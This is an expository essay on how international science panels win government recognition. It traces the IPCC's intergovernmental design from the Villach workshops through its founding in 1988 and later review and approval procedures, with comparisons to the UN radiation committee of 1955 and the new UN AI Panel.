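# Winning recognition for an international science panel on AI: the IPCC's route and the obstacles to agreement

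## What a science panel does and what it means for one to be recognized

A science panel is a standing body that reviews existing research on a disputed problem and reports to governments on what that research supports. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments have since set up panels on biodiversity and on chemicals and waste, and in August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created one for artificial intelligence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). None of these panels can give governments orders. Any influence they have depends on governments accepting them, which governments have done much more readily for some panels than for others.

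### Assessment, research and regulation

A science panel produces scientific assessments, which are structured reviews that judge the existing research on a question for people who must make decisions. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to help decision makers. "Formal" here means only that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and which authority issued it. An assessment must be made public, unlike the confidential advice that a ministry gets from its own scientists.

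Radiation safety shows how assessment differs from research and regulation. A research group follows survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan and counts their cancers. In an assessment, experts compare this study with others, such as those of patients and nuclear workers, judge which are sound, and state what the evidence as a whole implies about the risk from a given dose. A regulator then decides how large a dose a hospital technician may receive in a year. The regulator needs the assessment, but also has to weigh costs and decide how much risk is tolerable, which a literature review cannot settle.

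Governments with capable scientists could do all this at home. Their distrust of one another is a reason to do so, but it also makes a joint assessment worth having. Clark and colleagues report a long-standing view among scholars of international relations that officials assume other governments circulate information to gain an advantage. On this view, a "global" assessment is another way for strong countries to manipulate weak ones. But when a problem crosses borders, a country's welfare depends on what others do, and it cannot bargain with them over facts that they dismiss as its propaganda. It may also lack the data it needs, since no state can take measurements on another's territory without consent.

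In the mid-1980s Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, told a colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on the IPCC, recounts the remark. On Bolin's view, a government accepts a finding partly because its own people helped to reach it.

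### Two designs

The members of an intergovernmental panel are states, which choose its subjects and approve its main conclusions. The IPCC, with 195 member governments, is the model. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a study for the planners of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, describes what governments do at each stage of a report. The plenary, the meeting of all member states that governs the panel, commissions the report, elects a bureau of experts to lead the work, and approves an outline that fixes the report's questions. Governments nominate authors and later comment on the drafts. At the end they approve the summary for policymakers, a short version of the assessment written for governments. They approve it line by line, settling the wording of each sentence before going on to the next.

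An independent expert panel is made up of individuals who serve in a personal capacity and are responsible for the text. The head of an international organisation or a host government may choose them. For the UN AI Panel, the General Assembly does so on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The founding mandate sets the subject, and the members choose their questions within it. Governments may comment on drafts but cannot delete a sentence.

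Government control has drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues note that delegates have reworded passages of IPCC summaries and removed whole sections. *Origin and Design* adds that where states nominate the scientists, merit is not necessarily the main criterion. But a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily disown it when negotiations begin. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) say line-by-line approval secured the political support of all the IPCC's members, but concede that it slows the work and brings negotiation into the summaries. An independent panel can write faster and more bluntly, but a government that dislikes the result can say it never agreed to it.

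### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied water management, crop research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and found that decision makers apply three tests when choosing which scientific information to use. Information is credible if experts and users believe that the scientists did sound work. It is legitimate if governments and publics regard the process as fair and themselves as represented in it. It is relevant, or "salient" in the paper's terms, if it bears on a decision that someone has to make. For example, a farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rain will come, so even an excellent forecast of the season's total is not much help.

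These are judgements by particular audiences, so one government can trust a report that another doubts. Few users can check the science themselves, so they go by who took part, which organisations stood behind the work, and whether somebody's interests seem to have steered the result. Cash and colleagues also argue that each test has a threshold, and that an assessment that falls below any one of them fails however well it does on the others. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large review from the 1990s written for the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty. It addressed questions that hardly interested those governments, and they largely ignored it.

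Raising a panel's standing on one test can lower it on another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers will probably be more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science, which lowers the panel's credibility. Excluding officials protects credibility but risks repeating the failure of the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Credibility and legitimacy can also conflict, as they did at the UN in 1955 over four seats on a committee.

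### The radiation committee of 1955

By 1955 fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had alarmed the public in many countries. Eight states proposed a UN committee of scientists from eleven countries to collect and report data on radiation and its effects. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) records the argument that followed. The British delegate, Sir Pierson Dixon, wanted eminent scientists who had the respect of their colleagues worldwide. He thought eleven was the best number and said that geography should not be the main consideration. The American delegate agreed that a larger committee would be unwieldy. India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, warned against "creating an oligarchy in the field of atomic energy". Ecuador, speaking for twenty Latin American delegations, pointed out that the list gave four seats to the "Anglo-Saxon countries" and one to Latin America,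 and moved to add Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt.

Britain and the United States were defending credibility, while the Latin Americans were defending legitimacy. Menon's argument fits this trade-off less neatly. He suggested that countries with no commitments in the atomic field might be the best qualified to examine the facts in a scientific spirit. He had a point, since the three states that had by then tested nuclear weapons all had seats, and many readers would have doubted a small committee led by those states. The Assembly accepted the four extra members, bringing the total to fifteen.

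Those members were states, and each government designated its own scientists. Brazil preferred this to naming individuals because the committee could then draw on the resources of a whole country instead of one person. The arrangement led to a dispute over $43,000 of travel and subsistence costs, which the Assembly's budget committee had voted to pay. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), the United States objects that payment from UN funds would make the scientists appear to serve in a personal capacity, when they represented governments. The committee, now called the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, is thus closer to the intergovernmental design than its name suggests, but it has a short, fixed list of member states, while the IPCC includes nearly all states. The committee now has 31 members, whose representatives normally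 meet in plenary once a year.

### The marks of recognition

Recognition of a panel means that governments accept it. This has to be judged by whether they formally endorse the panel, take part in it, pay for it, and use its findings in decisions, because nobody can directly observe whether a government believes a panel.

The UN usually endorses a panel through a General Assembly resolution. A group of states sponsors a draft. One of the Assembly's main committees, in which all 193 member states have a seat, debates the draft, hears what it would cost and recommends it to the full Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* records that in 2019 the Fourth Committee heard that the year's draft on the radiation committee had no budget implications, adopted it without a vote and sent it on. The full Assembly often adopts a text without a vote too, after its president asks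 for objections and hears none. Any state may instead request a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's position. When the Assembly approved arrangements for a 2026 meeting on HIV/AIDS by 136 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, the United Nations named the three opponents as Belarus, North Korea and Russia. Negotiators who want to avoid such a count often use a silence procedure beforehand, in which they circulate a draft that counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. A General Assembly resolution does not bind governments as a treaty would, but it can create a UN body and fund it.

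The Assembly adopted the radiation committee's founding resolution without a vote, after rejecting two amendments. India wanted the committee to accept data from any source, including territories outside the UN system. The Assembly rejected that amendment by 28 votes to 21, with 8 abstentions, and a companion amendment on publication by 30 to 22, with 7 abstentions. The president then said he would consider the whole text adopted unless someone asked for a vote, and no one did. Earlier in the meeting, the Soviet delegate had complained that the text didn't call for an end to nuclear tests and that the committee had no place for the People's Republic of China, but had promised to support the text anyway. Adoption without a vote therefore shows only that no state objected strongly enough to request one, not that support was enthusiastic.

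Use of the findings is better evidence, and the committee's record on this is strong. It assesses radiation levels and their effects on health and the environment, but it does not set dose limits or enforce rules. Other bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), write the safety standards. The IAEA describes the committee's assessments as the scientific foundation for global standards on radiation protection. Velasco and colleagues think that separating assessment from standard-setting has preserved trust in the committee through periods of geopolitical tension. This is plausible, since a government that finds a dose limit too strict can contest the limit without attacking the science. The drawback is that the committee depends on others to act and cannot consider economic costs or the benefits of a technology. In *Efectos de las radiaciones atómicas* (2025), the UN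 General Assembly's resolution for the committee's seventieth anniversary, member states reaffirmed its independence and encouraged UN agencies to keep basing safety standards on its work.

Participation and funding look worse. Thirty-one states have seats, and the other 162 UN members can send data and read the reports but have no vote on them. Most of the money comes from the UN's regular budget, to which every member state owes a set share. The committee therefore does not depend on any one donor liking its conclusions, but it does depend on the UN having cash. *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors (OIOS), gives the approved budget as about $1.0 million for 2024 and $1.2 million for 2025. By March 2026 four of the secretariat's eight posts were vacant, partly because a hiring freeze across the UN Secretariat had blocked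 recruitment. Governments did little to fill the gap, with ten of them giving a total of $232,656 to the committee's voluntary trust fund over two years. By the end of March 2026 the fund held $3,651.

Four evaluations were up to two years late, and the committee had to postpone the annual session due in May 2026. The auditors describe friction with the UN Environment Programme, which hosts the secretariat, but report no dispute over the science.

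## How the IPCC came to be run by governments, 1985 to 1988

The IPCC's design took shape between 1985 and 1988, mostly in meetings of officials in Washington and Geneva that left little public record, whereas delegates had fought over the radiation committee's design in open session at the UN. In 1985, scientists invited by a few international organisations wrote the international assessments of climate change, and no government had to approve them. By 1988, governments controlled the assessments. The United States did more than any other country to bring about this change, although its administration mostly opposed action on climate change.

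### The scientists at Villach

Three organisations sponsored the assessments of the early 1980s: the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for national weather services; the UN Environment Programme (UNEP); and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. They held workshops in Villach, Austria, in 1980, 1983 and 1985. The October 1985 workshop had 89 participants from 29 countries, according to Hughes (2024) in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*.

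The participants came in a personal capacity, so nothing they agreed committed their governments. Their main conclusion, quoted in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), was that the first half of the 21st century would bring a rise in global temperature "greater than any in man's history". They recommended that scientists and policymakers start working together on possible policies, and suggested that the three sponsors create a small task force that could, if necessary, open discussion of a global treaty.

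Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, argues that the Villach group had little new science to report, and that what was new was which facts it stressed and how urgently it advised on policy. For example, the group gave more weight to greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. Hecht and Tirpak (1995), in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, explain that counting these gases meant warming would match that from a doubling of carbon dioxide by about 2030, earlier than previously expected. If Franz is right, a change in the findings can't explain why governments now took an interest in who wrote the assessments. A likelier reason is that the writers had begun to recommend policy.

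### An advisory group with "no money and no muscle"

Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, wanted a climate treaty. Governments had just signed the 1985 Vienna Convention, a framework agreement on the ozone layer that set general duties but no specific cuts, and he thought they could do the same for climate. After Villach he began consulting the WMO and ICSU about a convention. He also wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act.

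The consultations quickly led the three sponsors to set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986. Each sponsor nominated two experts. Agrawala lists six members, though some histories give seven. Bolin, one of the six, told Agrawala that he had been "very ambivalent" about the group's work because it had "no money and no muscle".

The group's sponsors had given it hardly any budget. Another member, Gordon Goodman, eventually got a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in late 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. Participants proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala objects that several members of the advisory group were too busy to have much influence on the workshops held in its name, and that choosing a tolerable rate of warming was a value judgement scientists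 had no special qualification to make. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026) adds that the group's private funding and its ties to outspoken environmentalists led people to suspect it of taking sides. It also doubts that so few people, however distinguished, could speak for all the disciplines involved.

More money would have solved some of these problems, but the group also had no formal connection to any government. It did not even have to report to the governing bodies of its three sponsors, where member states or member academies sat. One observer told Agrawala that the members were like private consultants to the heads of the WMO, UNEP and ICSU. Officials who would have to carry out any climate policy had no part in choosing the group's questions and mostly did not know what it was doing. In June 1987 the governments on UNEP's Governing Council did ask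 Tolba to take the group's findings into account when he reported on possible responses, but governments were free to use or disregard those findings. The group met for the last time in 1990.

### The argument in Washington

Tolba's letter to Shultz went to the National Climate Program Policy Board, a committee of US agencies, which debated a reply during 1986. The reply mattered because the United States emitted more greenhouse gases than any other country, paid the most towards the UN system, and had the most experience of assessing climate science. But it had no agreed position. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had published a cautious report, which Hecht and Tirpak compare to a flashing yellow light, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published one they compare to a flashing red light.

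The fullest account of the debate is by Hecht and Tirpak, who were both EPA officials. Most of the agencies on the board opposed negotiating a convention. Senior officials in Washington thought the evidence for warming was inconsistent and incomplete and did not justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy objected to the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The EPA and the State Department favoured a convention but suggested that governments might first prepare their own international assessment, since the evidence was in dispute.

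Agrawala suspects that the Department of Energy had other reasons for its complaint. The department had been producing its own assessment of climate change during the Villach workshops, and the two efforts competed for the same scientists, some of whom preferred Villach. Department officials had also tried to promote their work at the 1985 meeting, without much success. The complaint still had merit, because no government had agreed to anything in the Villach report.

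The agencies settled on a US proposal for "an intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. It would bring official experts into the process, as the Department of Energy wanted, and give opponents of regulation a delay while the study went on. The EPA and the State Department expected a joint assessment to make a treaty easier to reach, as ozone assessments had before the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement limiting ozone-depleting chemicals.

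The compromise also settled who would sponsor the work. The WMO was the obvious host but knew little about policy responses, so UNEP had to be involved. American officials had misgivings because Tolba had alienated some of their Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and they did not want him to run the climate issue the same way. Joint sponsorship would limit his control. ICSU dropped out because it was more interested in research than policy and, as a non-governmental body, fitted badly into an intergovernmental scheme.

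### From "mechanism" to panel

Sources disagree about when the WMO took up the idea and which of its bodies did so. Its Congress, the meeting of all its members, sat in Geneva from 4 to 28 May 1987, according to the United Nations' *World Meteorological Organization (WMO)* (1987). By Agrawala's account, the Congress asked the WMO's smaller Executive Council to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases. About a week later, which Agrawala places in early June, the Council asked the Secretary-General to set up an intergovernmental mechanism with UNEP. *Origin and Design* dates the Council's request to May and treats it as the founding of the IPCC. UNEP's *Global climate change* (1987), a Governing Council decision of 17 June, attributes the request to the Congress.

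Most of this is consistent with the Congress calling for the mechanism in May and the Council giving the formal instruction in the first days of June. WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988), adopted by the Council a year later, cites passages from the records of both meetings. UNEP's governments urged Tolba to "respond positively". Their decision describes the mechanism as "ad hoc" and calls for consulting governments before setting it up.

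The WMO also had reasons to act besides American pressure. John Zillman, an Australian meteorologist who later became the WMO's president, remembered several heads of weather services asking for such a mechanism at the May Congress. In the recollection that Dickinson College reproduces, the request came especially from developing countries, where governments kept asking the directors of these services whether global warming was real and the directors wanted to answer with authority. Hughes notes that some histories of the founding start with Tolba's letter and others with the debates and corridor talk in Geneva. Both can be right, since directors who already wanted something like it would have been more receptive to a proposal from Washington.

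Officials then spent most of a year working out what the mechanism would be, and Agrawala found much of this period hard to reconstruct. One proposal came from Hecht, then at the US National Climate Program Office, and Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist. Döös, who had worked with an intergovernmental panel that oversaw a global weather experiment in the 1970s, suggested a similar panel to assess climate change. After several agencies revised it, the proposal called for members from countries making major contributions to the subject and for adequate representation of every region. The United States never formally sent it to the WMO, partly because the US permanent representative there disliked the idea.

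The WMO went ahead anyway, after talks with UNEP. On 25 March 1988 its Secretary-General, G. O. P. Obasi, sent member governments a slightly altered version and asked whether they wanted to be represented on an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". This avoided a repeat of the 1955 quarrel over which countries deserved a seat, because each government could decide whether to take part.

The panel was legally founded after the invitations went out. The WMO's Executive Council met from 7 to 16 June 1988 (*Fortieth Session of the Executive Council*, 1988) and agreed in Resolution 4 to establish the panel. The IPCC's secretariat (2007) treats this resolution as the founding act. By then the panel had a secretary, N. Sundararaman, a US government scientist on loan to the WMO.

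Under the resolution, the panel would assess the science of climate change and the information needed to judge its consequences, and formulate "realistic response strategies". It would report to the governing bodies of the WMO and UNEP. Choosing a representative was "the sole prerogative of sovereign governments", though the Council hoped they would pick senior people with some knowledge of the science and the policy questions. If a government chose someone from its weather service, the Council preferred the person who represented the country at the WMO, usually the head of the service. The new panel started with a reporting line, a defined task and an audience in government, all of which the advisory group had lacked.

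*Origin and Design* calls the intergovernmental model unprecedented for a large scientific assessment. The scale was new, but states had already been members of the radiation committee for more than thirty years.

### Three working groups

The WMO and UNEP could have confined the panel to climate science, and Agrawala sets out the case for doing so. Physical scientists could make firmer statements about warming than anyone could about the damage it would do or the cost of preventing it, and including the weaker conclusions might reduce the authority of the whole assessment. A broad assessment would also be slower and more expensive. But only a broad one could show where the gaps between disciplines lay, and this was to be the first official international assessment.

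Sundararaman's career seems to have helped decide the outcome. From 1971 to 1975 he worked on the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, a large US study of how high-flying aircraft might affect the atmosphere, which covered everything from the physics to the social costs. He thought this was the right model and urged it on former colleagues in the US agencies. He also helped draft the WMO text of 1987, which mentioned the "magnitude, timing and potential impact" of climate change but not what to do about it. The WMO and UNEP added responses to climate change in 1988.

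The panel held its first plenary in Geneva from 9 to 11 November 1988. A contemporary report, *First Session of WMO-UNEP Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, records that 35 governments sent representatives. Malta had a draft resolution before the UN General Assembly that would ask the panel to examine science, impacts and responses, as well as existing climate law and the possible contents of a convention. Sundararaman's background papers therefore raised the possibility of five working groups. In his opening address, Tolba told the delegates to consider three, and most agreed. Working Group I would assess the science, Working Group II the impacts, and Working Group III the responses and Malta's legal questions.

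Negotiators had mostly settled the chairs beforehand. Britain would chair the science group and the Soviet Union the impacts group. American agencies disagreed about which group to ask for. Those that did climate research wanted the science group, while the State Department and the EPA wanted the responses group. After hours of argument at home and abroad, the United States took the responses group and appointed Fred Bernthal, a State Department official, as its chair. Bolin became chair of the whole panel, with vice-chairs from Saudi Arabia and Nigeria.

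The General Assembly adopted Malta's resolution as resolution 43/53, "Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind". UNEP (1989) dates it to 6 December 1988, and Hughes also has it passed by December, but Agrawala gives January 1989. The resolution endorsed the panel that the WMO and UNEP had created, giving it formal recognition within a month of its first meeting. It also asked the panel, through the heads of the two agencies, to recommend elements of a future climate convention, although some officials in Washington had supported an assessment in order to put off talk of a treaty.

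### What else could have happened

Agrawala asks whether governments needed such a panel. One alternative was to negotiate a convention straight after Villach, as Tolba wanted. The science was probably good enough. Agrawala judges it at least as strong as the science of ozone depletion when governments signed the Vienna Convention, and much stronger than the science of acid rain when European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution in 1979. But when talks on those two conventions began, a group of influential governments already wanted an agreement, and no such group existed for climate in 1985. Limiting greenhouse gases could also mean rebuilding the energy systems that whole economies depended on, so a treaty would need wide support among rich and poor countries. The Villach experts came mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves.

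The comparison with ozone is convincing about the politics, but it does not rule out a weaker treaty. The Vienna Convention committed its parties to very little, and governments might have signed an equally weak climate treaty a few years earlier than they did. Agrawala grants that precedent favored such a treaty. But governments lacked a reason to begin negotiating one, and judging by the record of the Washington debate, the United States would probably have opposed it.

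The sponsors could also have kept the advisory group and strengthened it. Agrawala's evidence shows why six people without a budget or a reporting line failed, but not that sixty well-funded scientists, drawn from every region and required to report to UNEP and the WMO, would have failed too. Such a group would have met most of the criticisms of the original, though not the Department of Energy's, because governments still could not have said that the text was theirs. It is harder to judge how much this would have mattered outside Washington.

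The process could hardly have started earlier. The WMO had created expert panels on climate change in 1974 and 1975, but too little was known then to interest policymakers. Even the World Climate Conference of 1979 caused more curiosity than alarm. Agrawala thinks the first real opportunity came immediately after Villach. If that is right, the sponsors lost only a year or two to the advisory group, a short delay by the standards of international organisations.

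Many people remember the IPCC as a product of 1988. That June, during severe heat and drought in the United States, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain that the warming of the 1980s was not due to chance. The Government of Canada's *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988) records that scientists, ministers and officials from 46 countries met in Toronto from 27 to 30 June and called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Michael Oppenheimer, who had attended the 1987 workshops, wrote soon afterwards that they had shaped the Toronto recommendations, which gave impetus to the IPCC.

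The dates rule out most of this. The WMO had asked for an intergovernmental mechanism a year before the Toronto conference and several months before the workshops. Even the session that adopted the founding resolution, in June 1988, ended eleven days before the conference opened. UNEP's decision of June 1987 mentions both the mechanism and Canada's plans for the conference, so governments already expected both. The summer of 1988 may still have affected how they received the panel. Agrawala allows that it could have raised interest in the new body, and Hughes describes Malta as building on that summer's momentum when it took climate change to the General Assembly.

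### Delay, control and representation

Several historians find it ironic that the IPCC drew its authority from a design that a reluctant Reagan administration had promoted to gain delay and control. The American Institute of Physics makes the strongest version of this argument, calling the administration the IPCC's "principal architect" and describing the rule that every participating government must agree to a report as an intended "recipe for paralysis". The panel turned the rule to its advantage, because critics found it hard to dismiss what all those governments had accepted.

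The wish for delay is well documented. Hecht and Tirpak write that some agencies clearly saw an assessment as a way to "buy time". They were insiders, but they worked for the agency on the other side of the argument and admit that they give an American view of events. Agrawala and *Origin and Design* both rely on their account of the debate over Tolba's letter, so the agreement among these histories is weaker evidence than it seems.

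There is less direct evidence that governments wanted control. Hughes reports that Peter Haas, a political scientist, believes governments created the IPCC to take charge of scientists who had pushed climate change up the agenda too fast. *Origin and Design* finds it likely that the United States wanted a firmer hold on decisions about cutting emissions. American actions in Geneva support this narrower claim. The Americans took the working group on responses, where they could argue that their domestic efforts were working and that nothing more was urgent, and left the science group, Working Group I, to a British chair. An administration set on controlling the scientific findings would have tried harder to get that group. Haas also points out that governments elect the panel's chair and can therefore keep out an effective scientist, but in 1988 they elected Bolin, who had sat on the advisory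 group that the panel was to replace.

The motives of those who wanted delay also explain only part of the panel's design. Without the EPA and the State Department, which wanted a treaty, the compromise might never have been proposed outside Washington, and heads of weather services were asking for something similar in Geneva. Sundararaman had much to do with the panel's broad scope, and Tolba with its three working groups. The summaries for policymakers came later, from a proposal Working Group I made in February 1989.

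The American compromise did make governments members of the panel, and this had the effect the treaty's supporters had hoped for. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the first years of the climate negotiations, told Agrawala that it had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Agrawala doubts that any single government could have produced a trusted panel on purpose. The US agencies, the WMO, UNEP and the other member states all wanted different things, and none could run the panel alone. This may have led them to accept an independent scientist as chair and open procedures that bound everyone. Agrawala offers this explanation as a possibility, but it accounts for the panel's reputation among scientists, which a wish for delay does not.

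Those who wanted to delay a convention had some success. Negotiations began only in 1991, after the panel's first report prompted them. If Agrawala is right that governments would not have signed a convention in 1985 anyway, the delay was shorter than the six years between those dates.

Bolin had wanted governments involved for a different reason, which was that countries left out of earlier assessments were distrustful. He asked whether "global credibility demands global representation". Rich countries had supplied most of the experts at Villach, but the Department of Energy objected that those experts had no official standing. A large panel of scientists from every region, working closely with officials, might have satisfied Bolin without giving governments the final word, but only government membership could satisfy the department.

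A panel open to every government met both demands in principle, but in practice it met the department's demand first. The 35 governments at the first session were less than a quarter of the UN's members at the time. Hughes says that thirty countries accepted the invitation and that only 11 of them were developing countries. Developing countries held several of the vice-chairs, but the chairs of the three working groups came from Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

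## How the IPCC earned acceptance after its founding, 1988 to 2010

The General Assembly endorsed the IPCC within weeks of its first session and well over a year before it finished a report, but many governments did not yet trust it. In 1990 Brazil and Mexico distrusted it enough to help move the climate negotiations away from the agencies that had created it. By the mid-1990s most of the world's governments sent delegates to its plenaries, and treaty negotiators were complaining that its reports came too slowly. Between its founding and then, the panel's members and officers had changed who took part, how experts checked the drafts and how governments agreed the conclusions, in several cases only after something had gone wrong.

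### Getting governments into the room

When the WMO invited governments to join in March 1988, Obasi wanted a panel that included the major emitters, the countries with scientific expertise and a fair spread of regions, but was still small enough to function. Agrawala considers these goals inconsistent. The first plenary agreed on a small core membership for each working group, but the panel dropped the idea in 1989 so that more developing countries could take part.

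By then the Soviet Union and most members of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich economies, were already sending delegates, so growth in attendance had to come from other countries. The number of non-OECD countries at the plenary rose from 14 in 1988 to 48 in 1990, when the panel completed its first assessment, and to 98 in 1995, when it completed its second.

A committee under Ripert, the future chair of the treaty negotiations, looked into what kept developing countries from taking part in the panel. It found that they had too little information about the problem, poor channels for spreading that information, few trained scientists, ministries that did not coordinate, and not enough money. The panel could do little about most of this, but it could pay for travel. In 1989 it spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by 80 experts from developing countries. Such trips eventually accounted for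 almost half of the annual spending from its trust fund, which depends on voluntary contributions.

The panel also reserved places for developing countries among its authors and chairs. During the second assessment, it had to pay for at least one expert from a developing country to attend each chapter team's meetings. Rules adopted in 1993 required every chapter to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and every working group to have two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

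Developing countries had less influence on the panel than their attendance suggests, however. Only a handful of the scientists in charge of chapters in the second assessment came from these countries, and authors often generalised about the whole world from data on a few rich countries. Roberto Acosta-Moreno of Cuba, who was in charge of one chapter, told Agrawala that the work had helped train more than 50 Cuban scientists, but that Cuba had started with more expertise than most. In many countries the weather service handled all dealings with the panel and passed little on to the ministries responsible for energy or transport.

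Participation is still uneven. According to Hughes and colleagues, about 120 of the 195 member governments attend a plenary and around 40 take an active part. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, so the divide is not simply between rich and poor countries. But delegates whose fares the trust fund pays may have to leave when a session overruns and miss the last hours, when governments often settle the hardest passages.

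The attendance figures are weak evidence of acceptance, because a government risks little by sending someone to a meeting at the panel's expense. Better evidence comes from 1995, when developing countries disliked a text and stayed to argue over it.

### From informal to formal review

The founders had not discussed how experts would check the drafts. The bureau first took up the question in February 1989, and a year later it let Working Groups I and II choose their own methods. Working Group I, on climate science, used a process similar to a journal's peer review, but with far more reviewers. Western scientists worried about the Soviet management of Working Group II, on impacts, and the bureau pressed the group to consult more widely. Lawyers and negotiators dominated Working Group III, on responses, and the bureau set no review requirement for it. Agrawala says the arrangement relied on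 scientific custom and trust, partly because the panel had no money for anything more formal.

After 1990, the panel found it harder to rely on custom and trust. Its first report had drawn heavy press coverage, and treaty talks were approaching. Two lobbying groups for the US fossil-fuel industry, the Global Climate Coalition and the Climate Council, began to look for weaknesses in the panel's procedures. In August 1991 the bureau called for the widest possible review of an interim report, so that governments would accept it. A task force then recommended the same procedures for all three working groups, and the plenary adopted formal rules in June 1993.

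Those rules set two stages of review. In the first, experts comment on the first draft. They include people who have published on the subject and people listed by governments or nominated by international organisations. The authors then revise the chapter and send it to all member governments and the first-round experts. For Working Group II's part of the 1995 report, between 20 and 60 experts read each chapter in the first round, about 700 people from 58 countries in all.

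Agrawala, who worked for Working Group II during that assessment, found three ways the system could fail. US industry groups sent in identical comments through individual experts, non-governmental organisations and the official US review, which made a minority opinion look widespread. Reviewers rarely wrote in to support passages they agreed with, so authors heard mainly from those who wanted changes. The authors themselves decided which comments to act on, and although the panel's technical staff could try to persuade them, a team that shared one strong opinion could ignore its critics.

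### Approving a summary line by line

In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) defines three levels of government endorsement, which differ in how closely governments examine the text. Governments "accept" the long chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced overall, without discussing each line. A synthesis report combines the working groups' findings, and governments "adopt" its longer part section by section. Only the summary for policymakers needs "approval", for which governments discuss every line.

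In August 1990 governments met in Sundsvall, Sweden, to approve the IPCC's first summaries. Agrawala quotes a British diplomat who remembered that the meeting opened with children's choirs and ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates on the podium shouting at one another. The American Institute of Physics reports that governments avoided complete deadlock only by accepting the working groups' summaries as they stood. It says this near-failure led to the rule, in force since 1993, that each working group must hold its own session to approve its summary by consensus.

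De Pryck describes such a session in *Governmental Approval*, drawing partly on her observation of the panel's meetings between 2014 and 2022. It usually lasts a week, with delegates seated in alphabetical order of country, facing a podium where the authors sit with members of the bureau. The chair opens a sentence for discussion. A delegate may object that it is unclear or one-sided, that the chapter does not support it, or that it prescribes policy. The authors reply and suggest wording that fits the evidence. If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair sends them to a "huddle" at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many are, they go to a "contact group", a formal meeting in another room with co-chairs from a developed and a developing country. Whatever they agree on goes back to the plenary, which accepts the sentence once nobody asks to speak.

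When governments can't all accept any wording, they can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the passage. The authors have some power to resist, because delegates know that a change made over their objections would expose the panel to severe criticism. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, recalled that the authors threatened to resign and that the two sides reached agreement the next day.

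The procedure is slow. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) records that delegates worked line by line through a summary whose text the authors had taken, often word for word, from reports the panel had already finished. The panel also needs consensus on its calendar. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* reports that governments have since approved outlines for the next assessment without agreeing when to deliver it.

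It also makes the summaries less plain. Small island states want strong language about risk, while oil producers want more about uncertainty and about gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries want to stress that rich countries produced most past emissions, while rich countries want to stress that developing countries will produce most future emissions. Agrawala points out that none of these emphases is more scientifically defensible than the others, so the authors cannot settle the matter by citing evidence. The resulting sentences are vaguer than the appeals from Villach and Toronto, but they are easier to defend because they include nothing like the Bellagio workshop's tolerable rate of warming.

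### The 1990 report and the climate convention

The panel's findings influenced governments before most of these rules existed. In 1990 Working Group I reported that, if emissions kept growing unchecked, temperatures would rise faster over the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. The Second World Climate Conference that November drew on the report and called for action. The General Assembly then opened treaty negotiations in a committee that first met in February 1991. Governments signed the resulting UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

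The panel gave the negotiators a starting point, because Working Group III had already drafted possible elements of a convention. Bolin addressed every session of their committee, and an updated report confirmed the panel's earlier findings just before the 1992 Rio meeting. A historian of the talks, quoted by the American Institute of Physics, thought that Working Group I's report had "seized the intellectual high ground" and undercut American efforts to use uncertainty as grounds for delay. Ripert told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have signed a convention without the panel.

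Ripert had chaired one of the panel's committees, so he was not a neutral observer. Hughes and colleagues are more cautious and accept that the IPCC may not have been the main driver. The other two working groups also had much less influence than the first, because their subjects involved more uncertainty and more value judgements.

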